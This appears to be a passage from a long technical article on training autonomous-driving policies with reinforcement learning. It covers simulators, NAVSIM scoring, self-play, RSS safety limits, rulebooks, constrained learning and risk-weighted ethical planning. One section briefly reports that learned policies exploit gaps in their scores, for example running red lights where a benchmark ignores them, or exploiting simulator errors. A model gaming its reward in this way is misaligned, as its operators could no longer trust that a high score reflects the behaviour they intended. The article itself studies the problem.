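| Learned world model | images or compact scene descriptions that a network generates | behave as the network predicts |
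| Self-play | usually positions and speeds without images | respond using the policy in training |

A replayed log can show whether the swerve would hit the other car at its recorded position. But that car carries on at its recorded speed, so the simulator may register a crash that a real driver would have braked to avoid. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, four of its 15 collisions involved pedestrians who kept walking until they hit a car that had stopped or was already taking evasive action.

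Reconstructed scenes can show what the cameras would see halfway through the swerve. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds them with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a filmed street as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. The images get worse for views that nobody filmed, in low light, and for pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they move. After a collision, the images become so noisy that the simulator ends the run. The other road users still replay their recorded movements, and the motion model leaves out tyre grip.

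Driving simulators built on game engines, such as the open-source CARLA, compute wheel friction and suspension, but their streets look computer-generated. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies that used CARLA and listed the transfer from simulation to real roads as a persistent problem.

In a learned world model, the simulated driver behind can respond to what the car does. Waymo says that traffic in its closed-loop simulator reacts naturally when its software swerves or brakes. But these reactions are predictions, and recordings contain few swerves to learn them from. If the simulated driver behind always braked in time, the policy would learn that swerving is safer than it is. Yang and colleagues argue that realistic images matter less for training than getting collisions and other drivers' reactions right.

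Self-play avoids the need to predict people by having every road user run the policy being trained. The car behind has therefore learned from its own crashes and will try to avoid another. But it reacts as the policy would, which may be much sooner than a surprised person would react.

### The NAVSIM score, term by term

Many researchers use the score from NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives mentioned earlier, directly as a reward. In the first version, the policy plans once from recorded sensor data, and the simulator follows the plan for four seconds while the surrounding traffic replays. The original score, called PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score), is

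PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply the total by 100.

- NC (no at-fault collision) falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) falls to 0 if the car leaves the road surface.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along its route, as a share of what was safely possible.
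- TTC (time to collision) is lost if the car comes too close to an impact in time, even if it never hits anything.
- C (comfort) is lost if acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, exceeds a limit.

An uneventful plan with 90% progress scores (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.96. A plan that brakes hard for a pedestrian and stops in time, with 40% progress and no comfort points, scores 0.58. If she appears so close that the plan also loses the TTC points, it scores 0.17. Hitting her would score 0, and so would swerving onto an empty verge, because a verge isn't part of the drivable area.

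The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

The new multipliers penalise driving in the wrong direction (DDC) and running red lights (TLC). LK measures lane keeping, HC measures comfort over the plan and the car's motion just before it, and EC measures whether successive plans agree. A filter removes the penalty for any failure that the human driver also committed in the recording. The hard test set also has a second stage, in which traffic can react and the synthetic images depend on the first plan.

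The current evaluation, version 2.2, corrects an inconsistency in how the filter worked, so scores from before and after the correction may not be comparable. Lian and colleagues report an EPDMS of 90.3 for human drivers on the standard test set, and Zhang and colleagues, using version 2.2, report 97.9.

### Adding rewards to imitation

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, using both an imitation loss and simple rewards. They sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest group, adding rewards cut failures by more than 38%.

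Gao and colleagues provide a more detailed comparison. They first trained a camera-based policy on 2,000 hours of expert driving, then picked 4,305 clips of risky, dense traffic and reconstructed each as a 3D scene. They used 3,968 scenes for reinforcement learning and the other 337 for testing. The reward consisted of four penalties: for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human driver's path, and pointing too far from the driver's direction. The researchers alternated reinforcement updates with ordinary imitation updates and varied the mix.

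| Reinforcement updates per imitation update | Collision rate | Rate of straying too far from the human path or direction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 8.4% |
| Reinforcement only | 14.3% | 8.0% |

VADv2, the best of the other imitation-trained systems tested, had a collision rate of 27.0%. With 337 test scenes, 8.9% is about 30 collisions and 13.7% is about 46, so the best mix is uncertain. The fall from about 77 collisions with imitation alone is too large to be chance. All these tests used the same kind of simulator the policy had trained in, with traffic that didn't react.

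RAD's design also limits what the policy can learn about emergencies. Straying too far from the human driver's path ends the run, just as a crash does, so RAD penalizes a wide swerve that the human driver didn't make. The system trains steering and speed separately, and the penalty for hitting a moving object changes only the speed output. The policy can therefore learn to brake from a simulated collision with a pedestrian, but it can't learn directly from that collision to steer around her.

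PaIR-Drive, the system of Lian and colleagues, addresses the lack of variety among sampled trajectories. It starts from a given path and builds a tree of alternatives that are further left, further right, faster or slower. GRPO then compares 15 of these using a NAVSIM-style reward. During training the starting path is the human driver's, and in use it comes from a separate imitation network. Adding PaIR-Drive to DiffusionDrive, an existing imitation-trained planner, raised the PDMS from 88.1 to 91.2 and the EPDMS from 84.3 to 87.9. With an older planner, Transfuser, PaIR-Drive raised the PDMS by 5.7 points, while applying GRPO to the imitation network itself raised it by 3.9.

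They also tested whether the policy can surpass the human drivers it learned from. On drives where the human scored below 80, they let PaIR-Drive modify the human's path. The average EPDMS rose from 50.0 to 60.8, mainly through better lane keeping and fewer red-light violations. This supports the claim that scored outcomes can correct bad examples. But the test used much the same score as the training reward, and a car on the road has no human path to start from. When PaIR-Drive works from its sensors, its PDMS is 91.2, still below the human drivers' 94.7.

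Some of the gain came from sacrificing comfort. Both of DiffusionDrive's totals went up, but its comfort score fell from 100 to 94.1, and the agreement between its successive plans fell from 87.6 to 74.0. In one test scene, the car ahead brakes heavily. The human driver braked too, but PaIR-Drive changed lanes, which keeps more of the progress points. Whether that was wise depends on how the drivers in the next lane would react, and in the first version of NAVSIM they can't.

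### Driving without human examples

Using the Gigaflow simulator, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy from scored outcomes alone, without any human driving data. The policy trained for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on a single eight-processor machine. The simulator has eight maps with a total of 136 kilometres of road, and it varies them by stretching, skewing and flipping them. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, and the same small network of six million weights controls them all. Each earns reward for reaching its goal and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movements.

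The weights on these rewards vary at random from one road user to the next, so some drive cautiously, others often run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Because the policy can't observe anyone else's weights, it has to learn to cope with all of these behaviors. The training algorithm, a form of PPO, discards moments at which the advantage is close to zero, which make up as much as 80% of the experience. This keeps routine driving from outweighing rare near-crashes, as it does in the imitation loss.

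The policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo's Waymax) without training on any of them. In self-play it averaged more than three million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. That figure can't be compared with a human crash rate, because the other road users were copies of the policy. In the more informative tests with recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault. Most of the others began with the car already in a collision or involved simulated traffic that drove into it.

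They treat one group of failures on CARLA similarly. About 20% of the policy's infractions there involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and didn't react to the car's evasive manoeuvre. The researchers argue that a policy could prevent these only by specialising in that kind of scenario. They may be right, but a child running after a ball may not react either, and training in simulation should be most useful for this sort of emergency.

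*CaRL* (2025) trains a driving policy with a very simple reward. At each step the policy earns the share of the route it has just completed. Breaking a softer rule, such as the speed limit, multiplies that amount by a factor below one. A collision ends the drive, so the car loses the reward it could still have earned. Earlier researchers had found such simple rewards too sparse to learn from in traffic and added separate terms for speed, position, direction and comfort. *CaRL* reports that raising the batch from 256 to 1,024 samples per update drastically improved results with the simple reward. It then outperformed a widely used complex reward, which did not benefit from the larger batch. If this holds more widely, engineers may have fewer reward weights to tune by hand.

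Later work on self-play has had more mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with an open-source simulator, PufferDrive, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance. This suggests that the method doesn't transfer easily, though it isn't a clean failure to replicate, because the researchers had changed the training process considerably.

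*SPACeR* (2025) raises a different objection, that a policy trained only on rewards may drive in ways people can't predict and so fail to coordinate with them. A small amount of human data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps had at-fault collisions in 28.9% of tests with rule-following simulated traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8%, but adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on 10,000 maps with no human data helped far more, reducing the rate to 3.2%.

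Most self-play policies receive the exact positions of nearby objects, which a real car must estimate from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to camera images. It uses a form of DAgger, the labelling method described earlier, because learning from rewards and images together would need far more experience. After light adaptation of its vision component, the policy also worked with real-world observations, though only in benchmarks, not in a moving car.

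### Learning from paths that nearly match a good one

Zhang and colleagues instead use outcome scores to find bad paths. Their network sampled almost identical trajectories, so they searched a library of about 16,000 possible paths. For each training scene, they kept paths that averaged 0.3 to 1.0 metres from the human driver's but had an EPDMS of zero. Such a path might pass slightly too close to a parked car and clip it. They found at least one such path for 85.8% of the training examples.

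The network then continues to imitate the human path, with an added penalty for approaching a failed one:

max(0, 0.9a − d),

where a is the distance between the failed path and the human path, and d the distance between the failed path and the network's plan. If a failed path lies 0.8 metres from the human one, the penalty begins when the plan comes within 0.72 metres of it. A plan identical to the human path has d = a and pays nothing. A further loss trains the network to rank the human path above the failed ones in that particular scene.

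On NAVSIM's hard test set, this raised the EPDMS from 37.7 to 40.4, while the same amount of extra imitation training raised it only to 38.2. On the standard set, the policy scored 93.3. Without further training, its overall score on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, rose from 27.2 to 30.6, but only because the easy scenes improved, from 64.0 to 81.7. The score fell from 16.1 to 14.2 in the hard scenes and from 12.6 to 10.8 in the extreme ones. This is disappointing for a method meant to teach safety limits. One possible reason is that paths within a metre of good driving carry little information about emergencies, in which the right manoeuvre may be several metres away.

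### What Waymo and Tesla report

Waymo calls closed-loop simulation essential for reinforcement learning. Its automated judge, the Waymo Critic, examines the millions of miles the company's cars drive each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. Unlike the critic networks described above, which predict a return, this system evaluates the car's behaviour, including its safety, compliance with traffic law, and how smoothly it turns and brakes. Human engineers can then concentrate on the most complex cases. Without a good Critic, Waymo says, its driving software risks "grading its own homework". A separate judge reduces that risk only where its mistakes differ from the policy's. If neither system has encountered a type of emergency, the Critic may approve a bad response to it.

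Tesla describes its training publicly mostly in release notes. Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), a third-party copy of the notes for a September 2026 update, lists an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. To improve how the car handles small animals, Tesla concentrated this training on harder examples and added rewards for "better proactive safety". For complicated traffic lights, it used difficult cases collected from customers' cars. The same update introduces Automatic Collision Evasion, which can switch on the self-driving software when a person driving manually isn't paying attention. A policy trained partly with rewards may therefore now take control at a dangerous moment.

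These are the companies' own statements, and outsiders can't check how much of either company's safety record is due to reinforcement learning. Tesla doesn't say in its notes how large the new rewards are or how many collisions they prevented.

### High scores and few real cars

NAVSIM's original score, the PDMS, no longer separates the leading systems well. Yang and colleagues list more than a dozen with scores between 89 and 92, and warn that small differences may be random variation. A high PDMS also doesn't reliably predict how well a system drives in closed loop. EvaDrive scored 94.9, about the same as a human driver, but completed only 40% of the tasks in Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with reactive traffic. AutoVLA, which scored 89.1, completed 58%. Each system's training differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

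Results on the harder tests are difficult to compare for other reasons. Yang and colleagues list a score of 52.0 for a system called EponaV2 on NAVSIM's hard set, while Zhang and colleagues list 36.1. The gap may come from the corrected scoring, different versions of the system, or both.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning also exploits whatever its score leaves out. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan ignores red lights and rewards progress, so running a light can improve a policy's result. CARLA, by contrast, penalizes running a light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. Yang and colleagues note that researchers usually tune the weights in a combined reward by hand, and that a policy can raise its total by improving on an easy component without driving better overall. A policy can also exploit a simulator's errors. If the traffic behind never hits a car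 that brakes suddenly, the policy can't learn that sudden braking risks a rear-end collision.

Testing a policy on a real vehicle requires permits, a safety driver and a suitable car, and few researchers have done it. Yang and colleagues mention a handful of such tests, but the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measures differ too much to compare the results. A policy can also be too slow to use. Zhang and colleagues' network needs 0.88 seconds to produce a plan, but the pedestrian who stepped out at 12 metres was only 0.86 seconds away. Other systems are much faster, such as Alpamayo-R1, which needs about 0.1 seconds from sensor input to plan.

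PDM-Closed, a planner that follows hand-written rules, scored highest in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on NAVSIM's hard set. It scored 56.6, compared with 40.4 for their own network. The best learned system scored 55.5 and relied on an additional network to score its trajectories. The comparison favours PDM-Closed because it receives the true position of every object and chooses its path by criteria much like those in the score.

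## The case for fixed limits outside the learned policy

A policy can drive millions of simulated kilometres without hitting a cyclist and still hit one later, and nobody can rule this out by reading its weights. By contrast, engineers can write a limit on following distance as a formula, prove its consequences, and test every planned trajectory against it. Supporters of fixed limits are usually content for a network to handle ordinary traffic, but they want written limits to govern emergencies, where the network has had the least training and mistakes do the most harm.

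Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that test driving can't supply the missing guarantee. They put a human driver's risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. Even a clean record wouldn't be conclusive, because a system that crashes once in N hours on average has about a 37% chance of driving N hours without a crash.

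They argue that simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator that correctly predicts one policy's crash rate can be wrong about the next. The new policy might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way nobody modelled. But the 30 billion miles assume a target a thousand times safer than human drivers. By the same calculation, showing that a car matches human drivers would take about 30 million miles. Waymo has driven over 200 million, although that total is spread across many versions of its software.

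### Automatic emergency braking and checking layers

The most familiar limit of this kind is automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have. A radar or camera measures the distance d to whatever is ahead and the closing speed v. The software uses these to calculate either the time to collision or the deceleration that would just prevent an impact, v²/(2d). The system warns the driver when this value passes one threshold and brakes by itself when it passes a stricter one. For the pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, the required deceleration is 8 m/s² from the first instant, which takes all the grip the tyres have. Carmakers set the system to brake late to avoid false activations, so it often makes a collision less severe without preventing it.

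MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government, linked vehicle records to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and the reduction rose from 46% for 2015 to 2017 models to 52% for 2021 to 2023 models. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the study in *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* as the largest of its kind by government and carmakers.

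This is good evidence that a simple limit outside the driver can prevent crashes. But the drivers were human, and such a limit would have less to correct in a policy that reacts in 0.2 seconds. The version for pedestrians was also much less effective, cutting single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9%. One likely reason is that a pedestrian can enter the car's path from the side with very little warning, while a car ahead is usually in view for some time.

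In some driverless cars, an onboard layer enforces the limits by checking each trajectory before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models with trillions of parameters "still hallucinate". In an August 2026 account for Waymo, he calls the company's independent checking layer a "hard backstop".

However, Waymo says this layer itself uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Even if the limits are fixed, the layer then relies partly on learned judgement to decide whether a trajectory breaks them. If the layer wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stay in her lane, it can approve a swerve into her path. Waymo also describes the layer rejecting a bad trajectory, but not choosing among several when all of them are bad.

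### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' own proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit someone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Give right of way, and don't insist on taking it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

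d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car, and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers about 7.2 metres before it starts braking and 18.5 metres while braking. The front car covers 12.1 metres before it stops. The safe distance is therefore about 13.6 metres, which a car at that speed covers in roughly one second.

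There is a short proof that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front. A collision can happen only after the distance has become unsafe. At the moment it becomes unsafe, the formula guarantees just enough room to respond and brake to a stop, so a car that always brakes from then on never runs out of room. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the argument for speed and following distance with a computer theorem prover and produces Python code to which the proof also applies.

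The guarantee no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than b_max or ice prevents the rear car from reaching b_min. Engineers could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the safe distance in the example would then be 25.7 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to decide which values to assume. The proof also assumes that positions and speeds are measured correctly, so it offers no protection if a sensor misses a pedestrian.

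RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The software works out the required response to each road user separately, then applies the strictest of the resulting limits, so it doesn't have to analyse every combination of cars at once.

The rule on evasive manoeuvres applies when someone else has failed to respond properly: "If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must do it." A manoeuvre is legal only if it avoids the collision, assuming the other road user carries on as before, and leaves the car out of danger. It must also begin in a way that respects the limits for everyone else nearby, and stay within set maximums for braking and sideways acceleration.

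These maximums can change what RSS requires. In the worked example with an empty lane alongside, a swerve at 6 m/s² moved the car 1.8 metres sideways. If regulators capped sideways acceleration at 3 m/s², the car would move only about 1.1 metres before reaching the pedestrian, which is probably just too little to miss her. RSS would then no longer require or even permit the swerve.

### Rules in order of priority

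Limits sometimes conflict. A car may have to cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone, and a planner that treats both rules as absolute can't do it. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy deal with this by ranking the rules.

Each rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns every possible outcome a number for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the number might be how long the car was speeding. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. It therefore crosses the solid line whenever doing so prevents a collision, however many lower-ranked rules that breaks. In a weighted score such as NAVSIM's, extra progress can make up for a lost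 comfort point.

Ranking can also let a trivial difference on the top rule outweigh a large one on a lower rule, because precisely measured outcomes almost never tie. Censi and colleagues offer two ways to reduce this problem. Engineers can give a rule a threshold, such as a minimum clearance from obstacles, so that all outcomes beyond it tie. They can also give several rules equal rank and add them together with chosen weights. But if they give injuries to two groups of people equal rank, they again have to decide how much each injury counts.

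A planner that follows a rulebook also has a way to choose when every outcome is terrible, because it picks the one the rules rank as least bad. Censi and colleagues tested this by giving a planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it couldn't avoid both.

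When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and measured them by impact speed, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the researchers changed only the ranking, so that avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

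The company's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups. But one ranking may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) proposes a rulebook that lets engineers reorder the groups for different scenarios. It also proposes an algorithm that swaps priorities until they best match which trajectories people say they prefer. Learning these preferences accurately is still difficult, according to the paper.

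### A penalty that rises while a limit is broken

Engineers can also build a limit into training while keeping it separate from the reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy collects rewards and, separately, safety costs. Training maximises the expected reward J_r on the condition that the expected total cost J_c stays at or below a limit d. The algorithm combines the two into one score,

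J_r − λ(J_c − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of each unit of safety cost. After each round of training, the price changes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose d is 1, η is 0.1, and the policy's current cost is 3. The price then goes up by 0.2, and it keeps going up until the policy becomes careful enough to bring its cost down to 1. If the cost falls to 0.5, the price drops by 0.05 and the policy can afford to be slightly bolder. Engineers no longer have to guess the right penalty for danger, only how much danger to allow. But the limit applies to the average over many drives, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash in a rare situation.

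Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, apply the method to swerving around an obstacle on a slippery road. Their safety cost depends on a safe set, meaning the situations from which the car can still stay out of trouble. They compute it as follows:

1. Give every moment a number h, which is negative while the car is clear of the obstacle and stable, and positive if it hits the obstacle or becomes unstable.
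2. Define V as the highest h the car would go on to reach if it responded as well as possible under the worst disturbances. A car that hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid it has a positive V. The safe set contains every situation in which V is zero or less.
3. Train a network to estimate V from recorded driving, because an exact calculation is impractical for a realistic model of a car. Five professional test drivers made more than 300 runs towards a stationary obstacle. With mirrored and shifted copies, this gave about 4.4 million samples, and about 35% of the trajectories ended in a collision.
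4. Charge no safety cost inside the safe set, and a cost that rises to a maximum of 1 outside it.

The safe set is itself a learned estimate and lacks the kind of proof RSS has. The policy controls only the steering, and a separate controller regulates the speed. The researchers compared their full method with two variants in simulation, averaging the results over ten random seeds.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Runs that also returned to the lane and reached the target |
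|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% |
| Safety cost based on the present moment only | 100% | 70% |
| Simpler update of λ | 100% | 90% |

The full method adjusts λ with a controller that also responds to accumulated violations and to whether the cost is rising. Looking ahead seems to have helped the car recover after the swerve. But every method avoided every collision, so these results can't show that the safe set prevents crashes. They also don't include a comparison with a policy trained without a safety constraint.

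They then tested the policy on a real passenger car at about 54 km/h, with electronic stability control switched off. On the slippery test surface, the car would have needed about 38 metres to stop, even with no delay. The comparison system planned a collision-free path and followed it using model predictive control, which repeatedly recalculates the best commands for the next few seconds. Both systems avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy did so more smoothly, with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s compared with 1.24 m/s, and a largest steering angle of 5 degrees compared with 11. The result is encouraging for a learned policy on a real car near the limit of grip, but the published comparison covers only one manoeuvre around one stationary obstacle.

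### When every action breaks the limit

In the hardest version of the worked example, the car can hit the pedestrian at 24 km/h or swerve into a cyclist or a wall at about 35 km/h. A rule that permits only collision-free trajectories would forbid all three. A planner that searches only among permitted trajectories would find none, and a checking layer would reject everything the network proposed. The car would still be moving, so engineers must decide in advance what it does when no trajectory is permitted.

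RSS avoids this gap because it specifies how the car must respond, whether or not the response succeeds. No legal evasive manoeuvre exists here, so the car brakes in its lane. But the rule only requires the car to brake at b_min or harder. A car that braked at 6 m/s² when it could have braked at 8 would comply and hit the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

A planner can instead choose the smallest violation. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines this approach with ranked rules. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses slacks, which are penalized amounts by which a planner may exceed a limit. The result depends on how engineers measure violations and rank the rules.

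| Fallback | What the car does | The choice about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h | whoever is in the lane is hit |
| Smallest violation, measured by impact speed | hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h | a slower impact with a person is better than a faster one with a wall |
| Smallest violation, measured by energy transferred to people outside the car | hits the wall at about 35 km/h | injuries to passengers don't count |
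| Ranked rules, with collisions that are the car's fault at the top | hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h, if stepping out was her fault | fault matters more than injury |

Censi and colleagues suggest measuring unavoidable collisions by the kinetic energy they transfer to human bodies. By this measure, hitting the pedestrian at 24 km/h is better than hitting the cyclist at 35 km/h, because the faster impact carries about twice the energy. The result for the wall depends on whether the passengers' bodies count and how much their seat belts and airbags protect them.

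Braking in lane slows the car before it hits anyone, other drivers expect it, and it doesn't transfer the danger to a cyclist who had nothing to do with the emergency. It also doesn't require the car to identify the people around it in a fraction of a second. These are good reasons to make it the fallback, but they concern who should bear a risk and can't be derived from the mathematics of safe distances.

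Constrained training has a similar gap. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the safety cost stops rising once the car is far enough outside the safe set, and the reward function deducts a fixed amount for any collision. Neither depends directly on how fast the car hits the obstacle, so training does little to teach the policy to slow down before a crash it can't avoid.

### Keeping the car out of the situation

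Defenders of fixed limits reply that this test covers the wrong moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues design their limits for extreme cases and say that a car should typically not need them. They accept that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't protect itself from everyone around it, and that it could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, and they prove that no collisions would happen if every road user followed the rules. On this view, an unavoidable collision usually means that somebody broke a limit a few seconds earlier, and enforcing that limit would do more good than refining the choice of whom to hit.

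In the worked example, a car travelling at 44 km/h could stop for someone who stepped out from behind the parked van 12 metres ahead. With the same delay and braking, the highest speed that allows a stop is about 30 km/h at 6 metres and about 20 km/h at 3 metres. A written limit could enforce any of these speeds beside every parked van.

But RSS lets the software assume that nobody behind the van will move into the road faster than some reasonable speed, because traffic would crawl if cars had to prepare for every hidden pedestrian. The guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out faster than that. Choosing that speed therefore also means deciding how much to slow traffic to protect children like her.

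## The case for weighing expected harm

A car is driving between a lorry in the left lane and a cyclist on the right. Moving left makes the cyclist safer but brings the car's passengers closer to the much heavier lorry, while moving right shifts the danger to the cyclist. Geisslinger (2024) uses this example in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* to show that every trajectory distributes risk among the people on the road, whether or not anybody intended it. The difference is negligible on one journey, but if driving slightly closer adds a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting each cyclist, a fleet that passes a hundred million cyclists will hit about ten more of them.

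Supporters of this view want developers to choose openly how risk is spread among road users. A policy that imitates people copies whatever spread the recorded drivers happened to produce. A reward that deducts the same amount for every collision treats a dented bumper and a dead pedestrian alike. Even a written limit such as RSS contains a judgement about acceptable risk, in the values it assumes for braking and for hidden pedestrians. If nobody chooses openly, carmakers have a commercial reason to favour their passengers, who are also their customers.

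On this view, braking in lane is also a choice that needs justifying, like any other response to an emergency, though it may still be the best one. In the trolley problem, the tram stays on its track unless somebody pulls the lever. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, point out that a trajectory planner has no such default, because it computes every path it considers.

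### Turning a crash into a number

Risk here means expected harm:

R = p × H,

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the injury it would probably cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 has the same risk, 0.05, as a 50% chance of one with a harm of 0.1.

To estimate H, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, start with how abruptly the crash would change each party's speed. For party A in a collision with party B, the change is

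Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where the m's are their masses, the v's their speeds, and α the angle between their directions of travel. The lighter party undergoes the larger change. If a car of 1,500 kilograms hits a pedestrian of 75 kilograms at 24 km/h, her speed changes by about 23 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h.

A second formula turns the change in speed into harm:

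H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

H is the estimated probability of an injury rated 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). It rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1. The researchers fitted the constants to US crash records, and c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. They made one version of the formula for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, who have a higher H at the same Δv because no car body surrounds them.

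The model leaves out age, sex and other personal features, which many ethical and legal guidelines forbid a car to weigh. It also ignores damage to property and doesn't rank death against lifelong disability. In the crash records, side impacts looked worse on the driver's side only because someone is more often sitting there. Without a correction, a planner might have favoured impacts on the passenger's side even when a passenger was sitting there, so the researchers made the two sides count equally.

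### From predicted positions to a trajectory

Geisslinger and colleagues built these formulas into a planner, which they published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The planner isn't a learned policy, although it uses a neural network to predict what other road users will do. Ten times a second, it goes through these steps:

1. Generate many possible trajectories.
2. Predict where each road user will be. The network receives their past positions, those of their neighbours and a map. For each tenth of a second ahead, it produces a bell-shaped spread of likely positions.
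3. Calculate how much of each spread overlaps with the car's own planned position. This gives the collision probability.
4. Multiply the probability by the harm at every moment, and take the highest value as that person's risk. Adding up the moments would count the same possible collision many times.
5. Sort the trajectories into four levels of validity, and pick the one with the lowest cost from the best level that isn't empty.

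One test of validity is a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. If every trajectory exceeds the maximum, the planner ignores comfort and progress and chooses among the trajectories by risk alone. This avoids the problem of a checking layer that rejects every option.

The risk cost combines four principles:

- **Least total risk**, also called the Bayes principle, minimises the average risk per person, (1/n) Σ Rᵢ, where n is the number of people and Rᵢ the risk to person i.
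- **Equality** minimises the average difference in risk, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, over all pairs of people.
- **Maximin**, which Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Its cost is (max Hᵢ)^γ, where γ is at least 1. Since H is below 1, a larger γ makes this term smaller.
- **Responsibility** discounts the risk to people who helped to create the danger. If rᵢ is person i's share of responsibility, the total includes only (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ. The planner never sets rᵢ to 1, because it would then not care at all whether that person was hurt.

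Engineers multiply each term by a weight and add the results. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests but don't recommend any particular values.

### Three principles applied to the pedestrian

Suppose the car in the worst version of the worked example carries two passengers. Suppose also that hitting the pedestrian at 24 km/h would cause a harm of 0.10, hitting the cyclist at 35 km/h would cause 0.25, and hitting the wall at 35 km/h would cause 0.06 to each passenger. These values are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the small risk to the passengers if the car hits the pedestrian or the cyclist.

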